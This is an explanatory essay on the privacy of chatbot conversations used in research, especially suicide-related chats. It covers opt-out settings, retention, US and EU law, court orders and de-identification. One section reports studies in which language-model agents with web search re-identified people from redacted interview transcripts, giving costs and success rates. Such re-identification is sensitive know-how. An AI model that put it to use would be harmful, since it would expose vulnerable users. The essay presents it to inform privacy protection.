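Switching off model training does not prevent all study of a user's chats, though the user may reasonably think it does. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), updated on 13 March, says that ChatGPT learns from users' conversations unless they opt out. The December help article, however, lists four reasons for human access and applies the opt-out to only one of them. Opting out should keep the psychologist from reading a chat just to improve the model, but it does not stop a moderator from reading it to investigate abuse. The list also covers only human readers, so it does not limit software that scans or counts.

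Anthropic says more explicitly that it will use conversations its systems flag for safety review, even after a user opts out. It uses them to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research". It makes the same exception for chats that users report. ConductAtlas's side-by-side text shows the same clause in the January and July versions of the policy, although the site's automated commentary describes the July version as widening the exception.

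If the man had opted out of training on Claude, the setting would have protected his cover letters but perhaps not the conversation about the wedding. This exception has a good safety reason, since a classifier trained only on willing users may miss other people's crises. But that reason supports telling users about the exception beside the switch, where they would see it. A separate switch for safety research would be better still, since some people who opt out of product development would gladly let their conversations be used for suicide prevention.

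In late 2025, turning off Gemini's main privacy setting kept Google from sending later chats to human reviewers or using them for training, unless the user submitted feedback. Google still stored those chats for up to 72 hours, partly for safety.

At OpenAI too, giving feedback overrides a person's choice to turn training off. The company says in its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, that it uses content for improvement if training is on or if the person provides feedback.

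### How long a flagged conversation lasts

When a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI and Anthropic usually remove it within 30 days. OpenAI may keep it longer for safety, security or legal reasons, and it cannot remove text that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Its policy sets no fixed limit on how long it may keep a flagged conversation.

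Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, an undated help article, gives retention limits. Anthropic keeps a conversation for up to two years if its systems flag it as violating the usage policy, and keeps the classifier's scores for up to seven. It keeps feedback for five years and may keep de-identified research data for longer. Because the scores can outlast the conversation by five years, a record of a suspected violation could remain after the text needed to check it has been deleted.

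OpenAI promises not to re-identify de-identified data unless the law requires it. According to a machine-written summary on ConductAtlas, Anthropic's policy lets it re-identify flagged content to enforce its terms. That would help a reader who finds a recent suicide plan and needs to reach the user, but it also means that removing the account name does not permanently unlink a conversation from the user.

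### Why HIPAA rarely applies

HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, does not cover a company that offers a general chatbot to the public, though many Americans assume that their health information is legally protected wherever they disclose it. The law binds health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and doctors, hospitals and other providers who bill or exchange certain records electronically. It also binds their "business associates", the contractors who handle patient information for them.

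Suppose a man tells a clinic psychologist that he plans to die, then types the same sentence to a chatbot. HIPAA covers the clinic's note of what he said but not the chat. If he downloads the note and pastes it into the chatbot, HIPAA still protects the clinic's copy but not the chatbot company's.

A chatbot can come under HIPAA when a hospital or insurer provides it. If a hospital pays a company to run an assistant that talks to patients after discharge, the company becomes a business associate and needs a contract limiting what it does with patients' messages. By default, OpenAI does not train on what people type into the version of ChatGPT it sells to healthcare organisations. Researchers would usually need patients' written authorisation to study their conversations with these chatbots, unless an ethics or privacy board waives that requirement or the data has been de-identified to HIPAA's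 standard.

HIPAA coverage of a consumer health feature depends on whether the company is acting for a provider or insurer. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists a separate privacy notice for the Health feature in ChatGPT, but such a notice does not bring a product under HIPAA. A person could connect years of medical records to a consumer chatbot and be protected only by the company's promises and other laws.

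This dividing line doesn't match how people feel about their chats. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Nearly half of the participants had discussed health with ChatGPT. Each participant judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their conversations, with the recipient, purpose, topic and safeguards varied at random.

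Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details all made sharing seem more appropriate. Neither the recipient (a hospital or a technology company) nor the purpose (research or advertising) had a detectable effect. This is some evidence, though not very strong, against the importance contextual integrity gives to recipients. As Tran and colleagues note, people may have disliked the sharing so much in every version that the recipient hardly mattered. The scenarios also did not ask about conversations people had during a personal crisis.

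### Deceptive promises and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that HIPAA doesn't cover if they deceive people or treat them unfairly. In 2023 it required BetterHelp, an online counselling company, to pay $7.8 million over allegations that the company had promised to keep users' health information private and then shared it with companies including Facebook for advertising. If a chatbot company promised that no human would read users' chats and then hired clinicians to read them, the FTC could bring a similar case.

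The FTC can hold a company to its promises, but a company can promise very little. Doing research would rarely violate a policy that allows "research". The FTC can also call a practice unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, but it would probably struggle to show such harm when a clinician bound by confidentiality reads conversations carefully. Its authority over deception generally does not cover true non-profits, so when Crisis Text Line, a non-profit, broke its promise about commercial use, the FTC would have found it harder to act than if a chatbot company had broken the same promise.

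The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which applies to certain personal health records outside HIPAA. The company must notify the FTC and the people affected when someone obtains their information without their authorisation. A breach can be a hack or the company's own unauthorised disclosure. The record must be able to draw information from more than one source and exist mainly for the person's own use. A chatbot feature that combines medical records with fitness-tracker data could qualify, but an ordinary chat about suicide probably would not, however damaging its release.

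### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 to protect health information that HIPAA doesn't cover. The act applies to information that can be linked to a consumer and that identifies the person's past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes health information that a company infers from other data, even by machine learning. A message about wanting to die very likely counts, and so does the suicide flag that a classifier attaches to it. A mistaken flag, such as one triggered by a scene in a novelist's draft, may also count as health data about the writer.

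A company covered by the Act needs consent to collect such data for a stated purpose, unless it needs the data to provide what the consumer asked for. Sharing the data requires separate consent, with a similar exception. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The man asked for a conversation, so the company may store his words to reply to him. Having a psychologist read them three weeks later is much harder to justify as necessary for that conversation.

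The Act has exceptions for security, fraud and illegal activity, but suicide research does not clearly fit any of them. It also exempts some public-interest research if an IRB or similar independent body approves, monitors and governs it and finds that the company has reasonable safeguards against privacy risks, including re-identification. This gives companies a practical reason to seek independent review that the Common Rule does not require.

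Consumers can sue under the Act, so a mistake could be expensive. Nevada has a similar law but does not let individuals sue under it. Courts have not settled how either law applies to a general chatbot, and companies may read them narrowly. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the consumer health policy it added in January 2026 as applying to people in states with such laws who connect outside health apps to Claude. That policy seems to exclude a suicidal user in Seattle who has not connected a health app, even though his messages fit Washington's definition of consumer health data better than a step count from such an app would.

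California's medical confidentiality law treats some digital services as healthcare providers if they market themselves as helping with mental health. An app that advertises therapy may therefore have duties that ChatGPT lacks, even if people tell both the same things. The state's general privacy law lets people limit certain uses of sensitive information, but only when a business uses it to infer characteristics about them. OpenAI says in its US policy that it does not process sensitive data for that purpose. Software that flags users who may be suicidal seems to infer something about them, so the policy should explain this statement more fully.

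### Laws that require counts of suicidal users

State chatbot laws, by contrast, push companies to look at users' conversations. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like replies and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. Companies disagree about how broad this definition is, but it could include a general chatbot that people use for companionship. Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol.

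From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must state how many times the operator referred a user to a crisis service in the previous year and describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. It may not contain personal information about users. The law also requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods, and it allows people injured by a violation to sue.

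The number of referrals depends on how well a chatbot detects suicidal users, as well as on how many it has. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 suicidal users in a year. One detects 900 and refers them all, while the other detects and refers 300. The second company reports a third as many referrals, and a careless reader could conclude that its users were safer. To interpret the figures, the state would need to know each classifier's error rates.

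SB 243 therefore gives companies a reason to check their classifiers on real chats, but it does not specify whether they may use chats from people who refused to take part in research. A company could use donated logs or simulated users for part of this work and check a small sample of real conversations under independent supervision. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts but does not require an annual count.

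### A lawful basis under the GDPR

The rules in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) depend more on the information and what a company wants to do with it than on whether the company is a hospital or a chatbot maker. Suppose the man lives in Berlin. As long as the company can link the chat to him, directly or with other data, it is handling his personal data, even if the psychologist sees only a code number.

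The company first needs one of six lawful bases for reading the chat. In its European policy, OpenAI relies mainly on "legitimate interests" for improvement and research. That basis requires a real interest, processing that is necessary to pursue it, and a judgement that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. Finding out whether a chatbot gives suicidal people dangerous answers is a real interest. Necessity is harder to show if researchers could use a tool like Clio to answer the same question without anyone reading the text. The balance also depends on what users reasonably expect, and few expect a stranger to read their most private messages.

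OpenAI also cites the protection of someone's vital interests as a legal basis for processing personal data, giving alerts about teenagers' safety as an example. This basis makes sense for a moderator trying to save a user's life, but a psychologist who opens the log three weeks later to grade the AI's replies can't use it, because she isn't trying to rescue the user.

A companion app can fail at this first step. In 2025 Italy's regulator fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for Replika's data processing as of February 2023, and that its privacy policy was inadequate. People use Replika for friendship and romance, so its logs contain much the same kind of material as the chats in the Stanford-led study.

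### A further condition for health data

The GDPR treats health data, including mental health data, as a special category, so a company needs a condition from Article 9 as well as a lawful basis to process it. The EU's highest court has held that information can belong in a special category because of what it reveals indirectly. The table of legal bases in OpenAI's European policy lists no Article 9 condition for research, though the company may have recorded one elsewhere.

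Explicit consent is the clearest condition for using health data. It must be freely given and specific, so a general acceptance of terms would not be enough. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it. Another condition covers vital interests, but it applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, which is not true of every suicidal user.

A condition for scientific research also exists, but it depends on an EU or national law that permits the research, is proportionate to its aim and protects people's rights. Germany's law allows some research on health data without consent if the researcher needs the data and the researcher's interest in using it substantially outweighs the person's interest in preventing its use. Ireland's stricter health research regulations generally require explicit consent as a safeguard, unless a national committee finds that the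 public interest significantly outweighs the need for consent. They also require ethics committee approval.

The Irish rules could matter a great deal because both companies name an Irish subsidiary as the controller (the organisation legally responsible for the data) for users in the European Economic Area. If a study of chatbots and suicide counts as health research, the Irish committee might have to decide whether anyone could read the logs without users' consent. A company could argue that it is studying software and not health, but that argument is weaker if clinicians are grading how the software responds to suicidal users.

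### The research rules and the right to object

The GDPR lets researchers reuse data collected for another purpose without having to show that the two purposes are compatible, and lets them keep it longer. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers should use no more data than they need, replace names with codes where they can, and work without identifying people if the study can be done that way.

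A company in the United States avoids ethics rules by describing its work as product improvement, but in Europe it may want to describe the same work as research. Privately funded work can qualify as research, but European regulators expect it to follow the scientific and ethical standards of its field. An internal dashboard of bad replies probably doesn't meet those standards. A study with a written protocol, independent review and published methods is much more likely to qualify.

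Users can object if a company relies on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override the user's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. National law may limit the right to object for research. The right may also be useless to users who do not know about a study, so the company would need to announce the study to all its users first.

The sister has rights too, because information about her drinking is her health data. Under Anthropic's policy for non-users, people in her position can request access to their data, its correction or its deletion, or object to its processing. But these rights are of little practical use to her, because she would have to know that her brother had written about her, and the company would have to find her in his log and verify her identity.

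The European Commission proposed changing some of these rules in November 2025, in a package called the digital omnibus. The proposal would define scientific research to allow for commercial aims, make it easier to reuse data for research and give AI developers clearer grounds for relying on legitimate interests. It would also narrow what counts as personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person. Companies can't rely on these changes unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to them. OpenAI's August 2026 policy still uses the existing legal bases.

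### When a court wants the logs

A company with good privacy rules may still have to hand conversations to its opponents in court. In May 2025, federal judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. The order covered chats that users had chosen to delete, including ones with no connection to journalism.

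OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats under that order ended in September 2025, but the dispute over old chats continued. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that almost none were relevant to the case. Another judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026. The courts thought that sampling, de-identification and an order restricting who could see the data gave users enough protection.

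If one conversation in 10,000 was a crisis conversation, the sample would contain 2,000 of them, even though nobody was looking for suicidal users. The people who wrote them had no part in the lawsuit, and most would never learn that a newspaper's lawyers might be able to search their text.

Governments can demand conversations as well. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for content between January and June 2026, along with 620 for other account information and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small compared with more than a billion users, but a single request can be very serious for the person it concerns. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a special protection in federal courts for what someone tells a licensed psychotherapist in confidence. A chatbot has no licence, so a user who treats it as a therapist can't count on that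 protection.

A research project can make this exposure worse by gathering the most sensitive conversations in one file. If the psychologist collects 500 badly handled suicide chats, a lawyer suing the company will want that file, and the company's lawyer may want it too, to try to show that a user who died was already ill. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping only the scores and deleting their copies of the text when they finish, unless a court order forbids deletion.

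American researchers can also get a Certificate of Confidentiality, which bars them from disclosing identifiable, sensitive research data in legal proceedings without the person's consent. The National Institutes of Health issues these automatically for the research it funds and accepts applications for other health studies. A certificate could protect a research team's copy of a conversation, but probably not the original on the company's servers, so a company would be misleading users if it told them the certificate made their chats safe.

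### One study under four sets of rules

Suppose a US chatbot company draws 2,000 flagged conversations from its users around the world. It removes the account names and pays six clinicians to grade the replies. A university researcher with no federal funding for the project helps design the grading scale and sees only the totals. She and the company publish these together. The company has an Irish subsidiary that is responsible for European users' data.

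If the company's classifier is as accurate as the one in the earlier base-rate example, only about 240 of the 2,000 conversations come from people in crisis, but the company has to treat all 2,000 as sensitive.

| Question | Ethics-board rules | Terms of service | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the clinicians read without asking each user? | Yes, because the Common Rule does not reach the company's own work | Usually, if the terms allow contractors to review flagged chats | Yes in most states; Washington may require consent or qualifying independent review | Only with a lawful basis and a health-data condition; Ireland may require explicit consent or its committee's permission |
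| Must someone independent approve? | Probably not, unless the university's own policy requires it | No | No, but approval may take the study outside Washington's Act | Yes under Irish health research rules; it varies elsewhere |
| Does opting out of training remove a chat? | The Common Rule does not make this a test | Not at Anthropic if the chat is flagged; at OpenAI it depends on why someone is reading | Only if the company promised it or a state law gives that right | Not automatically, but a formal objection may |
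| Can the university receive the text? | Yes, but its board may then have to review the work | More likely if the company de-identifies it | Washington may require separate consent for identifiable data | Yes, with safeguards and its own legal basis if the text is personal data |
| Can they publish the totals? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody is identifiable | Yes, if the totals are anonymous |

The Common Rule, the terms of service and privacy law agree only about the totals, which are the least sensitive part. They differ over reading the conversations because each applies different criteria. The Common Rule's application depends on who funds the research and what material the academic handles, while the terms of service depend on what rights the company reserved. US privacy law depends heavily on what kind of organisation holds the text and where the user lives, and EU law on what the text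 reveals.

Small changes to the study can therefore change which rules apply. If the academic asks to check 50 transcripts against the clinicians' grades, which would make the results more credible, her university's board may have to review the study and the company may need a new legal ground for sharing. Agreeing to see only totals would reduce the legal problems but make it harder for her to catch mistakes, so the rules can end up favoring less careful research.

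The company could also make the legal work much easier by dropping everyone in Europe and Washington State from the sample. But then all 2,000 conversations the clinicians read would come from people with weaker legal protection, and the company would learn nothing about how its chatbot answers a suicidal man who writes in German. A fairer design would apply the strictest sensible rules to everyone and let the academic check a sample of transcripts on the company's secure server without taking a copy.

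## How far de-identification protects the people in a conversation

Many legal and ethical rules protect the man's conversation only while someone can connect it to him. Once a company has removed enough identifying details, a researcher may be free to read about the wedding and the final warning without his consent or an ethics board's approval. How well removing details protects him depends on how much the company has to remove and whether anyone could still recognise him afterwards.

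### What the law counts as de-identified

HIPAA applies to few chatbots, but researchers often borrow its definition of de-identified data. The simpler of the two ways to meet it, called Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, most places smaller than a state, and all dates directly related to the person except the year. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The list includes a catch-all for any other unique number, characteristic or code, but it doesn't specifically cover details such as a family wedding, a drinking problem or a warning at work. HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) applies the standard to free text as well as form fields.

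The other way is to have a statistical expert determine that the risk of identification is "very small". Hunton's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*, a law firm's summary, notes that there is no numerical threshold for "very small". The expert's finding does not expire, although the organisation may need to revisit it as technology changes.

Under the Common Rule, whether data is identifiable depends only on whether the investigator can "readily" ascertain who the person is. The rule has no list of identifiers and does not require an expert's assessment.

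The GDPR has the most demanding test. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Anonymous to whom?* that the test considers every means "reasonably likely" to identify someone, taking into account cost, time and the state of technology. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published draft guidance on this test, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The draft would let organisations judge whether data is anonymous from the position of each organisation that holds it. The man's conversation could then be personal data for the company, which has his account, and anonymous for a university that receives only the text. But Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) says a contractor working on a company's behalf has to judge from the company's position. Clinicians whom the company hires to grade its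 chatbot's replies would therefore be reading personal data even if none of them could identify anyone.

The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) draft guidelines allow some risk of re-identification, as long as it is insignificant. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), a law that forbids re-identification can help meet that standard, but a contract that forbids it carries less weight. The EDPB presumes that people obey the law, but Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* lists evidence that can rebut this presumption, such as weak enforcement or particularly vulnerable data. Conversations about suicide seem to qualify as vulnerable data.

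Because the European test depends on cost and technology, a text can stop being anonymous even if its wording stays the same. A transcript that only a private detective could have traced in 2020 may now be traceable in a few minutes by anyone with a language model.

### What masking software leaves behind

Most de-identification software finds phone numbers and email addresses by their format, and finds names of people, organisations and places with a trained model, which is called named-entity recognition. It then deletes what it finds or replaces it with placeholders.

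Suppose a woman writes, "I'm Ruth, a nurse at Northfield General, and since Tom died suddenly in March I can't see the point." Masking software changes this to "I'm NAME, a nurse at ORGANISATION, and since NAME died suddenly in DATE I can't see the point." The software has masked every name and date, but anyone can still see that a nurse has recently lost someone close to her. In practice, it also misses some nicknames, misspelled names and places that the writer describes without naming.

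Topics and writing style reveal more. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then had a language model guess each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. On weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a model for being right and for not missing cases, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5% of a person's history contained most of the information it needed to guess country and gender.

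Knowing someone's country and gender is far from enough to identify them, and the model made systematic mistakes. It misclassified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical subjects with men, and it correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. But even a rough guess reduces the number of people who might have written a text. People also disclose a lot about themselves directly. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million original messages.

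### How a few facts can single someone out

A simple formula estimates how many people share two traits:

k = N × p1 × p2

N is the number of people in the group, p1 and p2 are the proportions with each trait, and k is the expected number with both. Suppose Ruth is a nurse in a town of 20,000, where 1% of people are nurses and 0.5% have recently had a bereavement as rare as hers. Then k = 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 1. The town has 200 nurses and 100 people with such a bereavement, so neither fact identifies her by itself, but only about one person is expected to fit both.

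That figure is an average, so it doesn't prove that Ruth is the only match. On average, about one other person also fits her description, which gives her roughly a 37% chance of being unique. Suppose she also mentions that she moved to the town in the past two years, as 10% of its residents did. The average number of other matches then falls to 0.1, and her chance of being unique rises to about 90%.

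The formula assumes that the traits are independent, meaning that nurses are no more likely than anyone else to have had such a bereavement. If an accident had killed the spouses of several nurses at the hospital, 5% of the nurses might match and k would be ten. Real traits are often correlated like this, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Hiding the name of the town helps less than one might expect. In a country of 60 million, the same two traits would match about 3,000 people. Four more details, each true of a tenth of the population, would bring that down to 0.3, and a long conversation can easily contain that many.

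People in crisis mention such details to explain what went wrong and why it has become unbearable now. The man mentions his age, his sister's wedding, her drinking, a former girlfriend and a final warning from his manager. A clinician also needs these details to judge the chatbot's replies. He plans to kill himself after the wedding, so a chatbot that overlooked it missed when he plans to do it. If the company deletes the wedding to protect him, the clinician can't see that mistake.

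### Experiments on interviews

The best evidence on re-identification comes from interviews. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 conversations in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work, with some details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. Li then used a language model with web search to look for matching publications, and confirmed six of the matches by hand. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

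Li matched six of 24 interviews (25%), but had selected ones that were likely to be traceable. The six make up about 5% of the scientists and 0.5% of everyone interviewed. Some matches were to a thesis, which points to one person because it has a single author. For the others, Li usually found a group of co-authors that included the interviewee. There was no official list of names to check the matches against.

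The interviewees often became identifiable gradually, as they added details in answer to the AI's follow-up questions. A chatbot that responds well to a suicidal person also asks questions, so better support can make that person easier to identify from the log.

Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to let it publish the raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had told the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Some participants may reasonably have taken this as a promise that nobody would identify them.

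In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the same scientists, chosen because they had discussed past research. Their system named 11 and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but again had no definitive answers to check against.

They also tested the system on cases where they knew the answers. It found up to 68% of the people it could have found (its recall) while 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). In one test, they removed direct identifiers from accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and then started from LinkedIn profiles to look for the same people's accounts. At 90% precision, recall was 68.3% with 1,000 accounts to choose from and 55.2% with 89,000. These people had openly linked their two profiles, so they were probably less careful about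 privacy than someone who wanted to stay anonymous.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the work to all 1,250 interviews. They counted a match only if a model named the same person in at least three out of four attempts, and found 43 matches (3.4%). This is a better guide than the earlier percentages to an ordinary interviewee's risk of being identified, though a consistent answer can still be wrong.

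To get reliable error rates, Wen and Li then created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had publicly answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The most successful models identified 47% to 48% of these people. Three models that anyone can download identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Masking names did not help much. In a sample of 143 interviews that models had previously traced, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% after software had masked the names. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job described alongside a project and the years it took.

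### What strangers could learn from a crisis conversation

These results probably overstate the risk that a stranger would identify the man from a single night's conversation. The interviewees talked about their careers, and those who could be traced had publications, websites or company pages that described the same work. In the artificial interviews, the models were far better at finding professors than actors, because a research topic and a university often identify one person. There is no similar public record of people who have had a final warning from their manager. Many chats are also very short. In one collection of 172,509 WildChat conversations, users wrote a median of 45 words per conversation.

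Crisis logs can be long, and longer records can be much easier to trace to a person. Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's posts across different film communities on Reddit, using only their opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both communities and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Participants in the Stanford-led study of delusions averaged about 250 conversations each, and several had already told their stories to journalists.

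Long logs also mix painful material with routine tasks. The man first used the chatbot for job applications, so his full log might contain several versions of his CV, which would still list his school, employers and employment dates after his name was removed. Career information like this made the interviewees traceable, and it would be in the same file as his suicide plan. A company therefore protects him much better by giving researchers only the crisis conversation than by giving them his whole log with the names masked.

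Some crises also leave public traces. An obituary may name Ruth as the surviving partner, and a local newspaper may report a suicide with the person's age and occupation. Users who died may therefore be easier to identify than those who lived, and the Common Rule no longer protects them.

Strangers can also get hold of conversations through leaks. Tran and colleagues cite a chatbot provider that accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs in 2024, and shared ChatGPT conversations, some containing medical records, that Google made searchable in 2025. Even basic masking would help a lot in such a leak, because most people who came across the man's conversation would not bother to work out who he was.

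A text that is safe today may also become traceable later. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people in the 143 sampled, unmasked interviews when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% of them at its highest reasoning setting. Nobody can take back a public dataset once people have downloaded it, so a company that publishes crisis conversations has to guess what models will be able to do many years later.

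A wrong identification can cause harm too. A stranger who asks a model to identify the man may get the name of someone else of about the same age who also has a sister. That person could then face questions about his mental health from an employer or a former partner, although he has never used the chatbot.

### Relatives, friends and colleagues

People who know the man threaten his privacy more than strangers do. His sister can recognise him without a web search from his age, 23, and the references to her wedding and her drinking. His manager may have given only one final warning that month, and could identify him from that. Masking names does almost nothing to stop people who recognise the events.

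None of the experiments above measured how often this happens. Few relatives read research papers, so any particular quotation is unlikely to reach the wrong person. But newspapers may reprint the most disturbing quotations, and a suspicious former partner could search a public dataset for a story they already know. The harm could also be greater, since people who know the user could confront him, fire him or use the text in a custody dispute.

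Standard privacy tests tend to miss this problem. For its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic assumed a "motivated intruder", a competent person with strong AI models and any information that a member of the public could reasonably obtain. This assumption is sensible for cluster descriptions, which contain no individual stories, but it would be too weak for a transcript, because the man's sister knows things about him that aren't public.

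According to the same document, narrowing a description to 20 possible people may be harmless if it concerns swimming, but much less so if it concerns ending a relationship. A suicide plan is more sensitive still. If a published quotation shows that one of six people in an office is suicidal, their manager may start watching all of them, so a researcher can't call the text safe just because it could describe any of the six.

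Companies should make the limits of de-identification clear to users. They could say that they remove names and account details, but that someone who knows a user might still recognise that user's story.

### The company already knows who wrote it

When a company de-identifies conversations for internal use, it hides users' names from some of its staff. Anthropic uses the term this way for its research interviews, where employees review responses without the person's user ID, such as an email address. This is worth doing because a psychologist doesn't need to know the user's name to grade the AI's replies. But the company still has the user's account and can usually link the conversation back to it, which would also let the company try to reach the user in an emergency.

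Some users try to avoid this by writing through services that hide their account and internet address from the chatbot company. But the company still sees the text and may be able to compare it with conversations from named accounts. Pham, Sheils and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on real conversations in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (2026). They treated older conversations as the company's records, hid who wrote the newer ones, and used software to match texts with similar meaning or wording.

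The software correctly linked at least one new conversation for up to about 10% of WildChat users with earlier conversations on record, while random guessing did so for no more than 1%. The software succeeded for 50% to 75% of programmers using coding assistants, although there were only about 30 of them. Longer gaps between the old and new conversations generally made linking harder, but automatically rewriting the text barely made it harder.

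These figures have a false-acceptance rate of 10%, meaning the software also wrongly matched up to 10% of people with no earlier conversations on record. Suppose 1,000 known users and 1,000 newcomers write anonymously. The software would correctly link about 100 of the known users, but it would also attribute about 100 newcomers' writing to someone else. A company that relied on such a link to contact a suicidal user could easily contact the wrong person.

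This test looked at linking one conversation to another, not at finding anyone's name. But if a company has names attached to the older conversations, linking a new conversation to them can also reveal who wrote it. A person in crisis who switches to an anonymous service may therefore get less privacy than they expect, especially if they describe the same problems in the same way.

### Rewriting and paraphrasing

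Rewriting a conversation protects people better than masking names, but it changes the evidence. Wen and Li compared several methods on the 143 interviews they sampled. The table shows the proportion of people identified, averaged across 12 model configurations.

| Protection | Characters changed | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
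| Identifying passages removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

The sample contained only interviews that at least one model had already traced, so the percentages are useful for comparing methods but would be lower for interviews in general. Averages also don't show how often a determined person could identify someone by trying several models. False details had the largest effect, but they stopped all the models from identifying the person in only 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models flagged the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and identified the person anyway.

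Removing identifying passages worked nearly as well as adding false details. Wen and Li trained a small model to find these passages by showing it which clues other models had used. The approach is promising for crisis conversations because a model could learn to mark a combination of job and bereavement that a name filter would miss. Researchers would first have to test it on such conversations, since clues to a person's career differ from clues to their family life.

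Replacing identifying details with false ones is risky in clinical research. Changing a user's sister to a cousin probably does little harm, but changing his age from 23 to 15 would alter what counts as a good reply. A clinician who knows why the conversation matters should choose the substitutions, and researchers should disclose in the published paper that some details were changed. Choosing substitutions this way takes time, so it suits a few published examples better than thousands of logs.

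Paraphrasing quotations mainly protects people from being found through a search engine. This makes sense for public Reddit posts, because anyone can search for a quoted sentence and find the account. Most chatbot conversations are not online, so a search would usually find nothing unless the text came from WildChat or a shared link. Relatives could also still recognize the person from a paraphrased story. "He intends to die once his sister is married" would tell the sister as much as his own words.

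Researchers can often avoid identifying a user by describing the person in general terms and quoting only the chatbot, whose replies they are studying. They have to check those replies carefully, because chatbots tend to repeat what people have told them. A composite case, which combines details from several users, is safer, but readers can't treat it as a record of anything that happened.

### Secure environments and access agreements

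In a secure environment, approved researchers read conversations on a system that stops them from copying the text out, so strangers don't get it. Crisis Text Line and Shout both used this approach. If the system also blocks the web, a researcher can't easily ask a search-enabled model who someone is. The conversations can stay fairly detailed, so the psychologist can read about the wedding and judge whether the chatbot understood it.

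The system where the conversations are stored does not prevent a researcher from recognising someone they read about. A company can reduce that risk by giving researchers conversations from regions other than their own and telling them to stop reading if they recognise anyone. It also has to check what leaves the system, since a researcher can write down a memorable story without copying a file.

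Secure access costs money and slows research down. Anthropic found its 2026 pilot slow and resource-intensive even though outside teams were not given conversations to read. Staff reviewed every cluster description by hand, and the outside teams could not keep revising their questions because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. A system that let academics read transcripts would need further checks on who they were and what they took away.

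Access agreements are much cheaper. Researchers promise not to identify anyone, share the text or use it for another purpose, and their institutions can discipline them if they break these promises. This discourages carelessness among people with a reputation to protect. Agreements are weak protection on their own, because someone can use a downloaded model to identify people on their own computer without the company finding out, and the agreement doesn't bind a person who obtains a leaked copy. Agreements work best together with a secure environment that records what researchers do.

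### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one record, whatever other information the person reading it has. It works by adding carefully chosen randomness. A procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

Pr(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ

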